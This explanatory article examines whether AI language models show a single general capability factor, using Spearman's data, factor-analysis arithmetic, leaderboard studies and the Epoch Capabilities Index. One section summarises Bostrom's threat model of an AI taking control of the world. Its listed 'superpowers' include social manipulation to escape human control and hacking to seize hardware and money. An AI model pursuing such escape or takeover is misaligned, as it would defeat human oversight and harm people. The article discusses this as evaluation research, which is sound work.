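# Whether AI systems have a general capability factor, and whether it raises every skill that bears on power

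## What a general capability factor is, and which skills bear on power

A general capability factor is a single dimension, estimated from test scores, that summarises the tendency of test takers who do well on one test to do well on others. The idea comes from the study of human intelligence, where psychologists usually call the factor *g*. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, the test takers are AI models, mainly the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that developers and outside researchers use to score the models. A model that scores high in mathematics usually scores high in programming, science and reading too.

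Some skills, such as persuasion, hacking and planning, could help an AI system, or the people who control it, gain resources or influence. If these skills rise along with scores on ordinary benchmarks, evaluators can treat benchmark progress as a warning, but if they depend on something else, evaluators have to measure each one separately.

### Spearman's finding in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, based on tests of 123 children and adults. At a village school in Berkshire, he measured how finely children could distinguish tones, shades and weights, and compared the results with rankings of their cleverness in class and their common sense outside it. At a school that prepared boys for Harrow, he used the boys' exam rankings in four subjects, their ranking in music, and their results on his own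 pitch test.

To compare the lists he used the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Let *x* be a boy's distance from the middle of the group on one test and *y* his distance on another. Then

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²),

where Σ means a sum over all the boys. If the boys who stand high on one test also stand high on the other, the products *xy* are mostly positive and *r* approaches 1. If the two orders have nothing to do with each other, the products cancel and *r* is near 0. Spearman's correlations for the preparatory school were these ("English" covers all the lessons taught in English, history and geography included):

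| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, with an average of 0.61. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests in a battery (a set of tests whose scores are analysed together) correlates positively. Spearman argued that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw, in different degrees, on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He thought that only closely related subjects had anything else in common. Two Latin exercises, for instance, shared an element that two French exercises lacked.

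Spearman concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination coincide completely, but his evidence was thin. The main pitch correlations were based on the 22 boys who took music lessons. He also corrected his figures for measurement error, which makes correlations look smaller than they are, and two of the corrected values were 1.01 and 1.04, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. He attributed the excess to chance, but errors large enough to push an estimate above 1 could also mean that the true value was somewhat below 1. Later psychologists who used larger sets of tests found that one factor did not account for all the correlations, and they added others.

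The positive manifold has held up much better. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes it as well established across many test batteries and populations, with a single component typically accounting for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human scores.

### The one-factor model

The simplest way to turn Spearman's explanation into mathematics is an equation for each test:

score = loading × factor + residual.

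The scores are standardised, so their average is 0 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. The factor is not observed directly. Each test taker has one value of it, which applies to all the tests. The loading is a fixed number for each test that shows how strongly the test is linked to the factor. The residual is the rest of the score, which reflects special knowledge, practice on that kind of question and luck on the day. In the pure one-factor model, the residuals of different tests are uncorrelated, so any two tests correlate only because of the factor. The correlation between two tests therefore equals the product of their loadings.

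Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.7. If a single factor explains these correlations, the loadings of any two tests must multiply to 0.7, so each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84. The factor accounts for the square of the loading, here 70 percent, of each test's variance, and the residual accounts for the other 30 percent.

Many studies of AI models use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores with the largest variance. This sum is called the first component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the variance could grow without limit. For four standardised tests that all correlate with each other at 0.7, the best weights are ½ each. The first component then has a variance of ¼ × (4 + 12 × 0.7) = 3.1, where 4 is the total variance of the tests and 12 × 0.7 comes from the twelve ordered pairs of tests.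 It therefore accounts for 3.1/4, or 77.5 percent, of the total variance.

That figure exceeds the factor's 70 percent, although the data are identical, because the component is a sum of the test scores and so includes part of their residuals. Published loadings also vary with the definition used. Krakauer uses "loadings" for the weights of the first component. In this example each weight is 0.5 but each test's correlation with the component is 0.88, so a weight of 0.5 in a four-test battery does not indicate a weak correlation.

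Spearman's table fits the one-factor model fairly well. Factor analysis, the family of methods that estimate such loadings, gives classics a loading of 0.96, French 0.88, pitch 0.67 and music 0.65. Multiplying the loadings gives a predicted correlation of 0.84 between classics and French, compared with an observed 0.83, and 0.43 between pitch and music, compared with 0.40.

The first component can explain a large share of the variance even when tests are weakly correlated. With four tests that correlate at only 0.3, it explains 47.5 percent. With four unrelated tests, it still explains 25 percent, because each of the four components explains an equal share. The share also depends on the choice of test takers. If the four tests with correlations of 0.7 are given to a narrower range of test takers, so that the spread of the factor halves while the residuals stay the same, the correlations drop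 to 0.37 and the first component's share drops to 53 percent, even though the tests are unchanged. Statisticians call this range restriction. Other things being equal, a sample that runs from small, old models to the newest large ones will show a stronger general factor than a sample of this year's leading models.

Even a high loading allows exceptions. If a test has a loading of 0.84, a test taker one standard deviation above average on the factor is expected to score 0.84 standard deviations above average on that test. If scores follow a bell curve, about 6 percent of such test takers will still score below average on it. Spearman knew of a similar exception in his preparatory school, where the best musician was "far from standing high intellectually".

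This arithmetic does not show what the factor is. Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, the statistical regularity, from *psychological g*, a single mental capacity that causes it, and notes that several theories accept the first while denying the second. The same doubt applies to AI models, whose scores could rise together because of shared training data, greater scale or a real common ability. Psychologists also devised the method for people, and it suits AI models less well because they are not independent draws from a population. Each release is an attempt to improve on earlier ones, and developers train models with known benchmarks in mind.

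### Skills that bear on power

The belief that intelligence brings power has a simple historical argument behind it. Humanity owes its dominant position to its brains and not to its muscles or teeth, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) wrote in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that he later followed with a book of the same name. In the book, published in 2014, he listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them and their uses:

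- intelligence amplification, with which the system improves itself;
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for building military force or surveillance;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest.

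Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if the system's ability exceeds, by a wide margin, the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A skill can bear on power well below that level. A program that persuades a few more voters than a human canvasser does, or breaks into one poorly defended company, gives its holder some power. *Power-relevant skill* is the broader term, for any skill that could help its holder gain resources, influence or control.

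Physical work should be added to Bostrom's six skills, which are all cognitive. Building and repairing weapons, factories and power stations takes physical work, and an AI system without robots must get people to do it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. Physical work is also the skill that general capability least obviously improves. The computer scientist Yann LeCun points to the Moravec paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still cannot do what any cat can (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*, December 2025).

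### The argument and its premises

The worry that progress in AI will bring all of these skills at once rests on three premises:

1. One factor accounts for most of the differences between AI models across tasks.
2. Progress in AI raises models' standing on that factor.
3. Every power-relevant skill loads strongly on it.

If all three hold, better models will tend to be better at persuasion, hacking, planning and physical work too, even if nobody tries to teach them these skills. Each premise needs its own evidence. A factor can explain most of the variation in scores on a set of written exams without having any known link to a skill the exams leave out. Correlations also don't necessarily carry over from one pair of measures to another. If a mathematics benchmark loads 0.84 on the factor, and hacking skill correlates at 0.5 with that benchmark, the correlation between hacking and the factor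 could still be zero or even slightly negative. A factor score only places a model relative to the others in the sample, so showing that models are rising on the factor requires a scale that connects old models with new ones. A pattern across many developers' models may also fail to hold between successive releases in one developer's series.

Scott Alexander's blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) makes the broad case for the argument. He says intelligence is a useful concept in the way strength is, because each is a group of abilities that go together closely enough to share a name. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands at 0.76. He expects a larger network with more training data to improve at a very wide range of cognitive tasks,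 as GPT-4 did over GPT-2, though perhaps not at every one. The SAT comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of his case, since both halves are written exams taken in one sitting. Their correlation is little evidence that skills as different as geometry and winning over a hostile audience also go together.

LeCun rejects the concept itself, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Humans are poor at chess compared with machines, for example. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that brains and the large models behind current AI are general because in principle they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This exchange, also reported by The Decoder, has little bearing on the three premises, because a system that could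 learn any skill may still be bad at those it has not learned, and a specialised system can have a positive manifold across the tasks it does perform. LeCun's other objection, quoted in Fortune (2026), is more relevant to them. He says that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence and that "we need the real world". If he is right, physical skill could lag behind benchmark scores for as long as models learn mainly from text.

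Another doubt is whether greater ability leads to greater power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that the brain grew much more before modern humans appeared than in the last small increase, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. One reader of the guide suggested that humans became powerful because they got better at transmitting culture, which need not be the same as general intelligence.

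### What "lifts" can mean

People who agree that general capability raises a skill may mean different things. One meaning is that the skill reliably follows general capability, so ranking models by the general factor gives much the same order as ranking them by the skill. A high loading on the factor is evidence of this for models like those in the sample.

Raising a skill can also mean raising it steeply. A loading cannot show this, because standardising the scores removes their units. Suppose persuasion and hacking both load 0.84, so they follow the factor equally well. Suppose also that, across models, the share of listeners who change their minds has a standard deviation of one percentage point, while the share of break-in tasks completed has a standard deviation of 20 points. One standard deviation more general capability then goes with less than one extra point of persuasion and about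 17 extra points of hacking, and only the rise in hacking is large enough to cause alarm.

The strongest meaning is that general capability alone is enough for the skill. Bostrom leans this way with his idea of *indirect reach*. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide in the same series, explains that different kinds of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but each could eventually produce the others and so do what they do. For example, an AI system with strong research skills might build itself social skills. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, answers that Bostrom moves between three senses of intelligence: the ability to do most of what human minds do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. The essay grants that skill at planning may help with science or manipulation, but says these clearly need much more. It considers a system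 with only the single-scale kind of intelligence highly unlikely to gain all six superpowers. That is a judgement without data, as the essay more or less admits, but its distinction between helping with a skill and being enough for it is sound.

A loading cannot settle that dispute, because the models in a sample may share whatever else the skill requires. If every model tested for hacking has been trained extensively on computer code and has the same software tools, hacking may track the general factor almost perfectly, but a model without that training and those tools may still fail at it. Spearman discussed a similar problem in people near the end of his paper, where he considered the complaint that high marks in Greek syntax do not show who can command troops. He proposed measuring how much general intelligence matters for a given post alongside specific abilities, instruction, force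 of will, physical constitution, honesty and zeal. Research on human experts has since tried to make part of that comparison, between general intelligence and experience in a field.

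## Studies that find one dominant factor in language-model scores

The premise that one factor accounts for most of the differences between AI models is the easiest of the three to test, because thousands of models have public benchmark scores. Since 2023, several researchers have applied Spearman's method, or a similar one, to these scores. They find that scores on different benchmarks are positively correlated (a "positive manifold") and that one dimension explains much more of the variance than any other, but their estimates of its share range from about 50 to 85 percent.

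### Factor analyses of public leaderboards

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analyzed the scores of all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The models ranged from a million to 180 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The leaderboard had 60 tests, of which 57 were subject exams from MMLU, a large collection of four-option questions, and the others covered school science, common sense and truthfulness. To exclude exams that were too hard, Ilić kept a test only if at least 80 percent of the models scored 26 percent or more, just above the level of guessing. His table of loadings lists the 23 tests that met this standard.

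The average correlation between tests was 0.84, and the first factor accounted for 85.4 percent of the variance. Most loadings were above 0.9. The lowest were 0.57 for the truthfulness test, 0.74 for college mathematics and 0.78 for a test of global facts. The average model got 31 percent right in college mathematics, so luck probably explains much of the variation in those scores, and the low loading is weak evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

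Three of Ilić's four criteria for choosing the number of factors supported one factor. The fourth, parallel analysis, which compares the factors with those found in random data, supported two. The second factor raised the variance explained only to 87 percent and mainly accounted for the truthfulness test, so Ilić left it out.

He also checked whether the factor depends on the choice of tests. He drew 20 tests at random, split them into two groups of ten, extracted a factor from each group and correlated the models' scores on the two factors. The correlation averaged 0.99 over 100 repetitions. Since nearly all the tests were MMLU exams, this mainly shows that different sets of MMLU subjects rank models similarly. In an analysis of 88 models on ten tests from GLUE, a language-understanding leaderboard, the factor again explained 85 percent of the variance in scores.

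Many entries on such leaderboards are light modifications of the same few base models, so 1,232 models amount to far fewer than 1,232 independent cases. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), by Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac, addressed this problem. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates and models that had disappeared from the site. They then treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and nearly the same name. That left 591 models, with scores on twelve tests of common sense, reading, knowledge and mathematics. Two larger samples, with looser rules about duplicates, gave much the same results.

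All 66 correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human test batteries. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions, even though both came from the same elementary mathematics exam. The average model scored below 33 percent on each set, so guessing may again be part of the reason.

Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, as in theories of human intelligence, but that model gave impossible values (negative variances). A single factor fitted poorly too. They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on the general factor and some tests also load on an independent group factor:

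score = general loading × general factor + group loading × group factor + residual.

The group factor covered the knowledge and reading tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, the average of its twelve squared loadings. The 85 percent figure comes from the 2023 preprint and the 66 percent figure from the 2024 paper. The two studies used different models, tests and methods.

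Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor in both studies, with correlations of 0.48 in the preprint and 0.54 in the paper. In the later sample, the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. Size left most of the variance unexplained, and Ilić and Gignac point to other influences such as the quantity and quality of training data.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word intelligence, because Gignac and his colleague Eva Szodorai define intelligence in terms of performance on *novel* tasks. A person who solves an unfamiliar puzzle shows intelligence, while a person who has studied similar puzzles for years may show only achievement, or expertise. Language models learn from so much text that testers can rarely be sure a question is new to them. Ilić and Gignac also cite Watson, a system that IBM built to play the quiz show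 *Jeopardy!* and that beat two of its champions in 2011. They leave open whether language models' scores reflect intelligence or achievement, noting that developers are not supposed to train models on the tests. A general factor of achievement would still rank the models correctly on the tests in the battery, but it would give less reason to expect the same ranking on a skill that no developer had trained.

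### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Leaderboards like these contain mostly small, freely downloadable models. Epoch AI, a research group, also collects scores for the leading commercial models. It compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. One sentence in Epoch's notes on method reverses these two medians, but its summary of the result and its newsletter, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, both give the higher figure for pairs from the same category.

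Some of these correlations are imprecise, because Epoch accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. Two unrelated benchmarks that share five models will show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single correlation, but a wide spread of model release dates can raise all the correlations.

This agreement between benchmarks is Epoch's reason for summarising them in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The main obstacle is that few models have taken the same tests. Old models score near zero on new benchmarks, new models score near 100 percent on old ones, and testers often skip both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this with a formula for the score of each model on each benchmark:

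score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73 percent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 27 percent when it is one unit below. With a steeper slope, a small difference in capability produces a large difference in score.

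Suppose model A scores 73 percent on an old exam and 27 percent on a new one, and both exams have a slope of 1. Then A's capability is one unit above the old exam's difficulty and one unit below the new exam's, so the new exam is two units harder. If model B scores 73 percent on the new exam, B is two units more capable than A, even though B never took the old exam.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what a complete table would hold. A computer program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The solution is not unique, because adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one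 benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes only models with at least four benchmark scores.

Because the formula assumes a single dimension, the evidence for one is how well the formula predicts scores, not the existence of the index. On average, its predictions accounted for 71 percent of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

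The index also supports the premise that AI progress raises models' scores on the factor. The estimated capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, even though the estimates don't use release dates.

### A second component that picks out Claude

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data without assuming a single dimension. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. He then ran a principal component analysis, in which the first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a hard science exam to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark.

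The second component was barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does simulated office work or builds a factory in a video game, and negative weights to video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's said that this pattern described Claude. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

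Burnham thinks this reflects Anthropic's focus on coding and computer use. The statistical case is borderline, but the errors that Ho and colleagues found show the same pattern. The two analyses share most of their data, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Burnham also asks whether the large first component is "deep", meaning that it reflects one underlying ability, or "contingent", meaning that it results from developers' separate work on every skill. Scores alone are not enough to answer this question.

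### Why the share of variance differs

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 23, mostly MMLU exams | factor analysis | 85% |
| Ilić | 88 | 10 from GLUE | factor analysis | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | bifactor model | 66% |
| Burnham | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | principal components, gaps filled | about 50% |

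The share of variance that the first component explains depends heavily on the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac published correlations for 591 models. A principal component analysis of only their seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense gives a first component that explains 93 percent of the variance, while the same analysis of only the five mathematics tests, on the same models, gives 71 percent. Burnham's benchmarks range from mathematics to video and computer use, so a lower figure is to be expected.

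Differences in method also explain some of the gap. The first principal component of all twelve of Ilić and Gignac's tests would account for about 76 percent of the variance, ten percentage points more than their general factor does. This is partly because the bifactor model assigns some of the variance that the knowledge and reading tests share to the group factor instead of the general one.

Range restriction also affects the share of variance that one factor explains. Ilić's sample ran from tiny models that could do little more than guess to some of the largest models available for download. Burnham required each model to have eight scores on recent benchmarks, which excluded most old and obscure models and tends to lower the share.

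Missing data can raise or lower the share. In Ilić's main table only 0.02 percent of the scores were missing, but Epoch's data have many gaps. Filling a gap with a value calculated from similar models makes benchmarks look more alike, because that value lacks the independent quirks of a real test result. If the models are a poor match, the filled-in values add noise and make benchmarks look less alike. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a scale like Epoch's to 64 benchmarks and then tried to check the residuals for further factors. Too few models had taken the same tests for that analysis, so Zhu leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several.

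For these reasons no single percentage describes language models in general. The sign of the correlations has been much more stable than their size.

### The objection that the index has no natural unit

Even if one dimension is enough to rank the models, the distances between their scores may mean little. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A thermometer does, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30. But if one student gets six answers out of ten right on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, though nobody can say by how much.

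In the ECI, the distances between capability scores depend on the S-curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50 to 73 percent and a rise from 73 to 88 percent each count as one unit of capability. With a straight line that stopped at 0 and 100 percent, the second rise would count as only about two thirds of the first. Both curves fit the data about equally well, so the fit doesn't show which is right. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the S-curve explained 86.4 percent of the variance and the straight line 86.8 percent.

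Lewis concedes that this choice hardly changes the overall results, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models. He is more worried that the benchmarks change as models improve. The formula gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope but assumes the same basic curve for all of them. If that assumption is wrong, a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Around then, developers began releasing models trained to reason at length, and researchers began publishing many new reasoning tests. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from tests that suit the new models better, though he calls his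 evidence far from conclusive.

His last point would apply even to a perfectly spaced scale. Such a scale would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and those odds need not rise at the same rate as whatever people mean by capability.

Epoch can agree with much of this, since its guide to the index already describes absolute values as meaningless, and Ho and colleagues write that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. But the guide also calls the scale linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes the claim that the scale is linear, which the formula cannot prove.

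A better reply is to translate scores into results on particular tests, as Epoch AI does, because those results don't depend on how the index is spaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130 on the index, solved 7 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems and 1 percent of FrontierMath, a much harder set. GPT-5, which scores 150, solved 87 percent and 25 percent.

Epoch can also point to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Hours are a real unit, but Lewis doubts that they are a unit of capability. At a 50 percent success rate, Claude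 Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* also helps interpret the scores by placing human baselines on the same scale as the models. This can show roughly which people a model matches on the tests, but a one-point gap may not reflect the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale.

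Zhu used a capability scale to estimate how fast the price of AI falls when capability is held constant. Six of the ten benchmarks that link old models to new ones looked suspect, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998) but cut the estimated fall in price from 59 to 32 percent a year. When Zhu accounted for uncertainty in the capability scores, using the method planned before the study, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

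The objection therefore barely weakens the finding that models which rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. It matters more for claims about how steeply persuasion or hacking rises with general capability, because an estimate in percentage points per unit of the index depends partly on the choice of curve and benchmarks. Comparing two named models' results on tests of general capability and of persuasion or hacking does not depend on those choices.

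## Studies that find several factors

A dominant factor still leaves part of the variation in scores unexplained. Burnham's second component, which separated Claude models from the others, was too small to show whether the remaining variation has its own structure. Other researchers have looked for that structure by using more tests, analyzing answers to individual questions, or including people among the test takers. They found between three and eight factors. Most of these results are compatible with a strong general factor, because the number of factors depends partly on how the analyst chooses to describe the correlations.

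### Three factors in early language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had between 410 million and 530 billion parameters. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56.

A three-factor model scored best on a criterion that balances fit against simplicity. Comprehension (summaries and questions about a passage) explained 33 percent of the variance, language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text) explained 31 percent, and reasoning (mathematics problems and abstract patterns) explained 17 percent.

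Larger models did better on all three factors, with correlations of 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, were better at reasoning (0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). Tuning could plausibly weaken language modelling, since a model that has learned to write like an assistant may predict ordinary web text less well. But only eight of the 29 models had instruction tuning, and they came from three developers, so the tuning may not be the cause of these differences.

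The three-factor solution also fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 0 means a fit no better than assuming the tests are unrelated and 1 means a perfect fit. Researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues blamed the small sample, and found much the same three groups of tasks with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples.

"Revealing the structure of language model capabilities" concludes that these capabilities are "not monolithic", but the three factors it finds correlate with one another: 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. Fitting the one-factor model to these correlations, with the three factors treated as tests, gives loadings of 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. The exact loadings mean little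 with 29 models, but the result is compatible with a general factor underlying all three.

### How one set of correlations can yield different factors

Suppose a battery has two coding tests and two reading tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8, and tests of different kinds correlate at 0.6. Two uncorrelated factors can reproduce these figures exactly, and they can do so in more than one way:

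| | General factor | Coding-versus-reading factor | or: Coding factor | Reading factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coding test | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Each reading test | 0.84 | −0.32 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives their predicted correlation. Both descriptions predict the same correlations, 0.8 and 0.6. The left-hand description has a general factor that explains 70 percent of the variance and a second factor that explains 10 percent. The right-hand description has no general factor, only a coding factor and a reading factor that explain 40 percent each.

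Rotation is the statistical term for moving from one description to the other. It changes the loadings but not the fit. Many rotation rules favour loadings that are either large or close to zero, because that makes the factors easier to name. These rules tend to spread a general factor over several narrower ones. A report of several factors is therefore evidence against a general factor only if the groups of tests are nearly unrelated to each other, and in this example they correlate at 0.6.

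The number of factors a study finds also depends on its choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. A single factor explained 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The paper treats this as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. A narrower factor can only show up if at least two tests share it. If a battery has only one test of a skill, the variance specific to that skill becomes part of the residual.

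### Six structures compared on 4,000 models

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared several possible structures directly. They used more than 4,000 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, on general knowledge;
- GPQA, on graduate-level science;
- MATH Level 5, on hard school mathematics;
- BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of difficult puzzles;
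- MuSR, on "soft" reasoning from scattered information;
- IFEval, on following precise instructions.

The researchers analysed the answers to individual questions instead of benchmark totals. The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many to fit at once, so 400 times they drew a small random set from each benchmark and fitted all six structures to it.

They judged the structures in two ways. The comparative fit index measures how well a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. AUC, calculated on answers the researchers had held back, is the probability that the structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows the medians.

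| Structure | Assumption | Fit index | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | one ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Single factor | one ability for all questions | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | a general ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | one ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.91 |
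| Correlated bifactor | the same, with benchmark factors free to correlate | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The bifactor structure has the same form as the one Ilić and Gignac settled on, but here every benchmark has a factor of its own. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(*a* × general factor + *b* × benchmark factor − difficulty),

where σ is the S-curve from the Epoch index, and *a* and *b* are fixed for each question. Take questions with *a* = *b* = 1 and difficulty 0. Model A has a general factor of 1 but a mathematics factor of −1, and model B has 0 on both. Each has a 50 percent chance on a mathematics question. On another benchmark, where neither has a special strength or weakness, A's chance is 73 percent and B's is still 50. Equal mathematics scores can thus hide different levels of general capability.

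Accurate prediction alone does not prove that a general factor exists. Independent factors predicted held-out answers almost as well as the bifactor structure, because they too estimate each model's ability on each benchmark separately. But they reproduced the correlations between questions very badly, since they rule out any link between benchmarks. A single factor captured much of the correlation but missed each model's particular strengths, and its median AUC was lower, at 0.87 against 0.91 (the means were 0.90 and 0.95). Only structures with both general and benchmark-specific factors did well on both measures. Of the structures that predicted well, the bifactor reproduced the correlations best.

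The evidence for the benchmark factors is weaker than the table suggests. Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so that the labels meant nothing, and fitted the structures again. Pooled over all repetitions, the fit index was 0.76 for the single factor, 0.84 for the bifactor with the true labels and 0.80 for the bifactor with shuffled labels. Nearly half of the bifactor's advantage over the single factor therefore comes from its flexibility.

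The benchmark factors also differ in how reliably they are measured. On a scale from 0 to 1, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, the instruction-following factor 0.68 and the mathematics factor 0.62. The other four were between 0.25 and 0.29. So the study gives good evidence of a general factor and fair evidence of separate factors for instruction-following and mathematics. Bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor in human data, but nobody has tested whether they do the same for language models.

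### What size and post-training change

A stronger reason to take some of the benchmark factors seriously is that they respond differently to how developers build models. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each factor varies with a model's number of parameters and with labels that describe its training. One label marks models that take questions in a chat format, which usually means they have had instruction tuning. The table gives the estimated effects in units of each factor's scale.

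| Factor | Ten times more parameters | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| General | +1.05 | −0.22 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +0.52 | +0.08 |
| Mathematics | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | +0.07 | −0.66 |
| Soft reasoning (MuSR) | +0.04 | −1.03 |
| Mixed puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | −0.08 | +1.82 |

Model size mainly raises the general factor. It also improves knowledge beyond what the general factor explains, perhaps because larger models can store more facts. The remaining benchmark factors hardly change with size, so larger models' gains in graduate science and puzzles come through the general factor.

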